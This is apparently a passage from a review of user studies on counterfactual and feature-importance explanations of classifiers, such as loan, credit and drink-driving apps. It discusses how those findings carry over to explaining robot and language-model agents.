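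Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared more styles of explanation. Their 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some had an AI without explanations, and the rest had an AI with similar past cases, feature importance, rules or counterfactuals. Feature importance did not make decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, though participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, people with counterfactuals relied on it more and found the task less demanding. As with the house prices, some of the gain may come from people following good advice more readily.

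Ratings of counterfactuals did not match their effectiveness in either experiment. Counterfactuals were popular in the internship experiment but no more effective than a plain list, while in the loan experiment they were effective but harder to understand.

### Earlier results point both ways

In a study by Warren and colleagues, 127 people learned to predict whether an app would classify a drinker as over the legal limit for driving. After each practice case, some saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Others saw a causal explanation using the same feature, such as that the 5 units had put him over the limit, and the rest saw only the outcome. Everyone then predicted new cases without help. People who had seen counterfactuals predicted better than those who had seen only the outcome, but no better than those who had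 seen causal explanations. People still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy.

Participants predicted more accurately for features with categories, such as a full or empty stomach, than for quantities such as body weight. Most methods that search for counterfactuals ignore this difference. For the robot, "if the floor had been dry" may be easier to learn from than "if the battery had been at 19%", even if a distance measure ranks the second one higher.

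Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with an app that gave advice on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the app than people without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

Upadhyay and colleagues review several older studies that compared counterfactuals with explanations based on feature importance. Feature-based explanations helped people understand the software and judge its uncertainty better when the task was to predict whether an offender would commit another crime, but not in an unfamiliar task about forests. In a medical assessment, clinicians and laypeople were less likely to follow wrong advice when they saw counterfactuals. Judges who tried counterfactuals for pretrial decisions first misread them and then ignored them.

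Ratings alone show only small differences between types of explanation. *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) asked 280 people to judge explanations of credit decisions. About 75% found counterfactuals understandable, compared with 70% for both plain statements of the most important features and longer explanations with an "even if" clause. Only about 40% thought the counterfactuals had enough detail, the same as for the plain statements.

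The number of features made more difference. About 35% of people thought an explanation with one feature was detailed enough, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. Explanations with two features were the easiest to understand. Methods that always look for the fewest changes may therefore leave out detail that people want. A manager might prefer "one person and a dry floor" to "an empty corridor", even though the first changes more features.

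### What classifier results can show about agents

Findings about how people read counterfactual explanations of classifiers probably carry over to agents. A single choice by an agent is much like a classifier's decision, and "if the corridor had been empty" has the same form as "if your income had been higher". A manager who hears one counterfactual may, like the career counsellors, treat it as the only remedy. The manager might then send the staff home when a dry floor and one person fewer would have been enough.

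The tasks carry over less well to agents. A rejected applicant wants to change the decision, whereas someone who works beside a robot usually wants to anticipate it. The most similar task in the classifier studies is predicting new cases, and the results for it conflict. Counterfactuals helped people predict the outputs of the drink-driving app but not those of the house-price AI. The app applied a fixed formula to five features, and people practised on 40 cases. The house-price AI combined hundreds of decisions on ten features, and the first set of explained examples had 20 houses. If simplicity and practice account for the difference, the house-price result is the better guide to a neural policy with many inputs.

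People can watch an agent act, unlike the software a bank uses to judge loan applications, so an explanation of an agent has to add something to what they can already see. In StarCraft II, people learned almost nothing about the agent's next move from the video alone, so explanations could add a lot. They could add much less for a slow robot that makes the same few trips every day.

Classifier experiments also can't test explanations that depend on time. They have no equivalent of the COViz videos, because a classifier takes no further actions after it labels a case. They also can't show whether people learn an agent's priorities from a series of its choices, which was the hardest part for participants in the RACCER study.

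None of these experiments tested people on an agent built on a language model. Such an agent can answer "why not?" with a fluent counterfactual, but models' counterfactuals about themselves are often wrong. Many of the career counsellors liked counterfactuals because they were specific, but false ones can be just as specific. A useful experiment would give people true and false counterfactuals, let them test some by changing the agent's instructions and running it again, and measure whether they learned to tell which were true.
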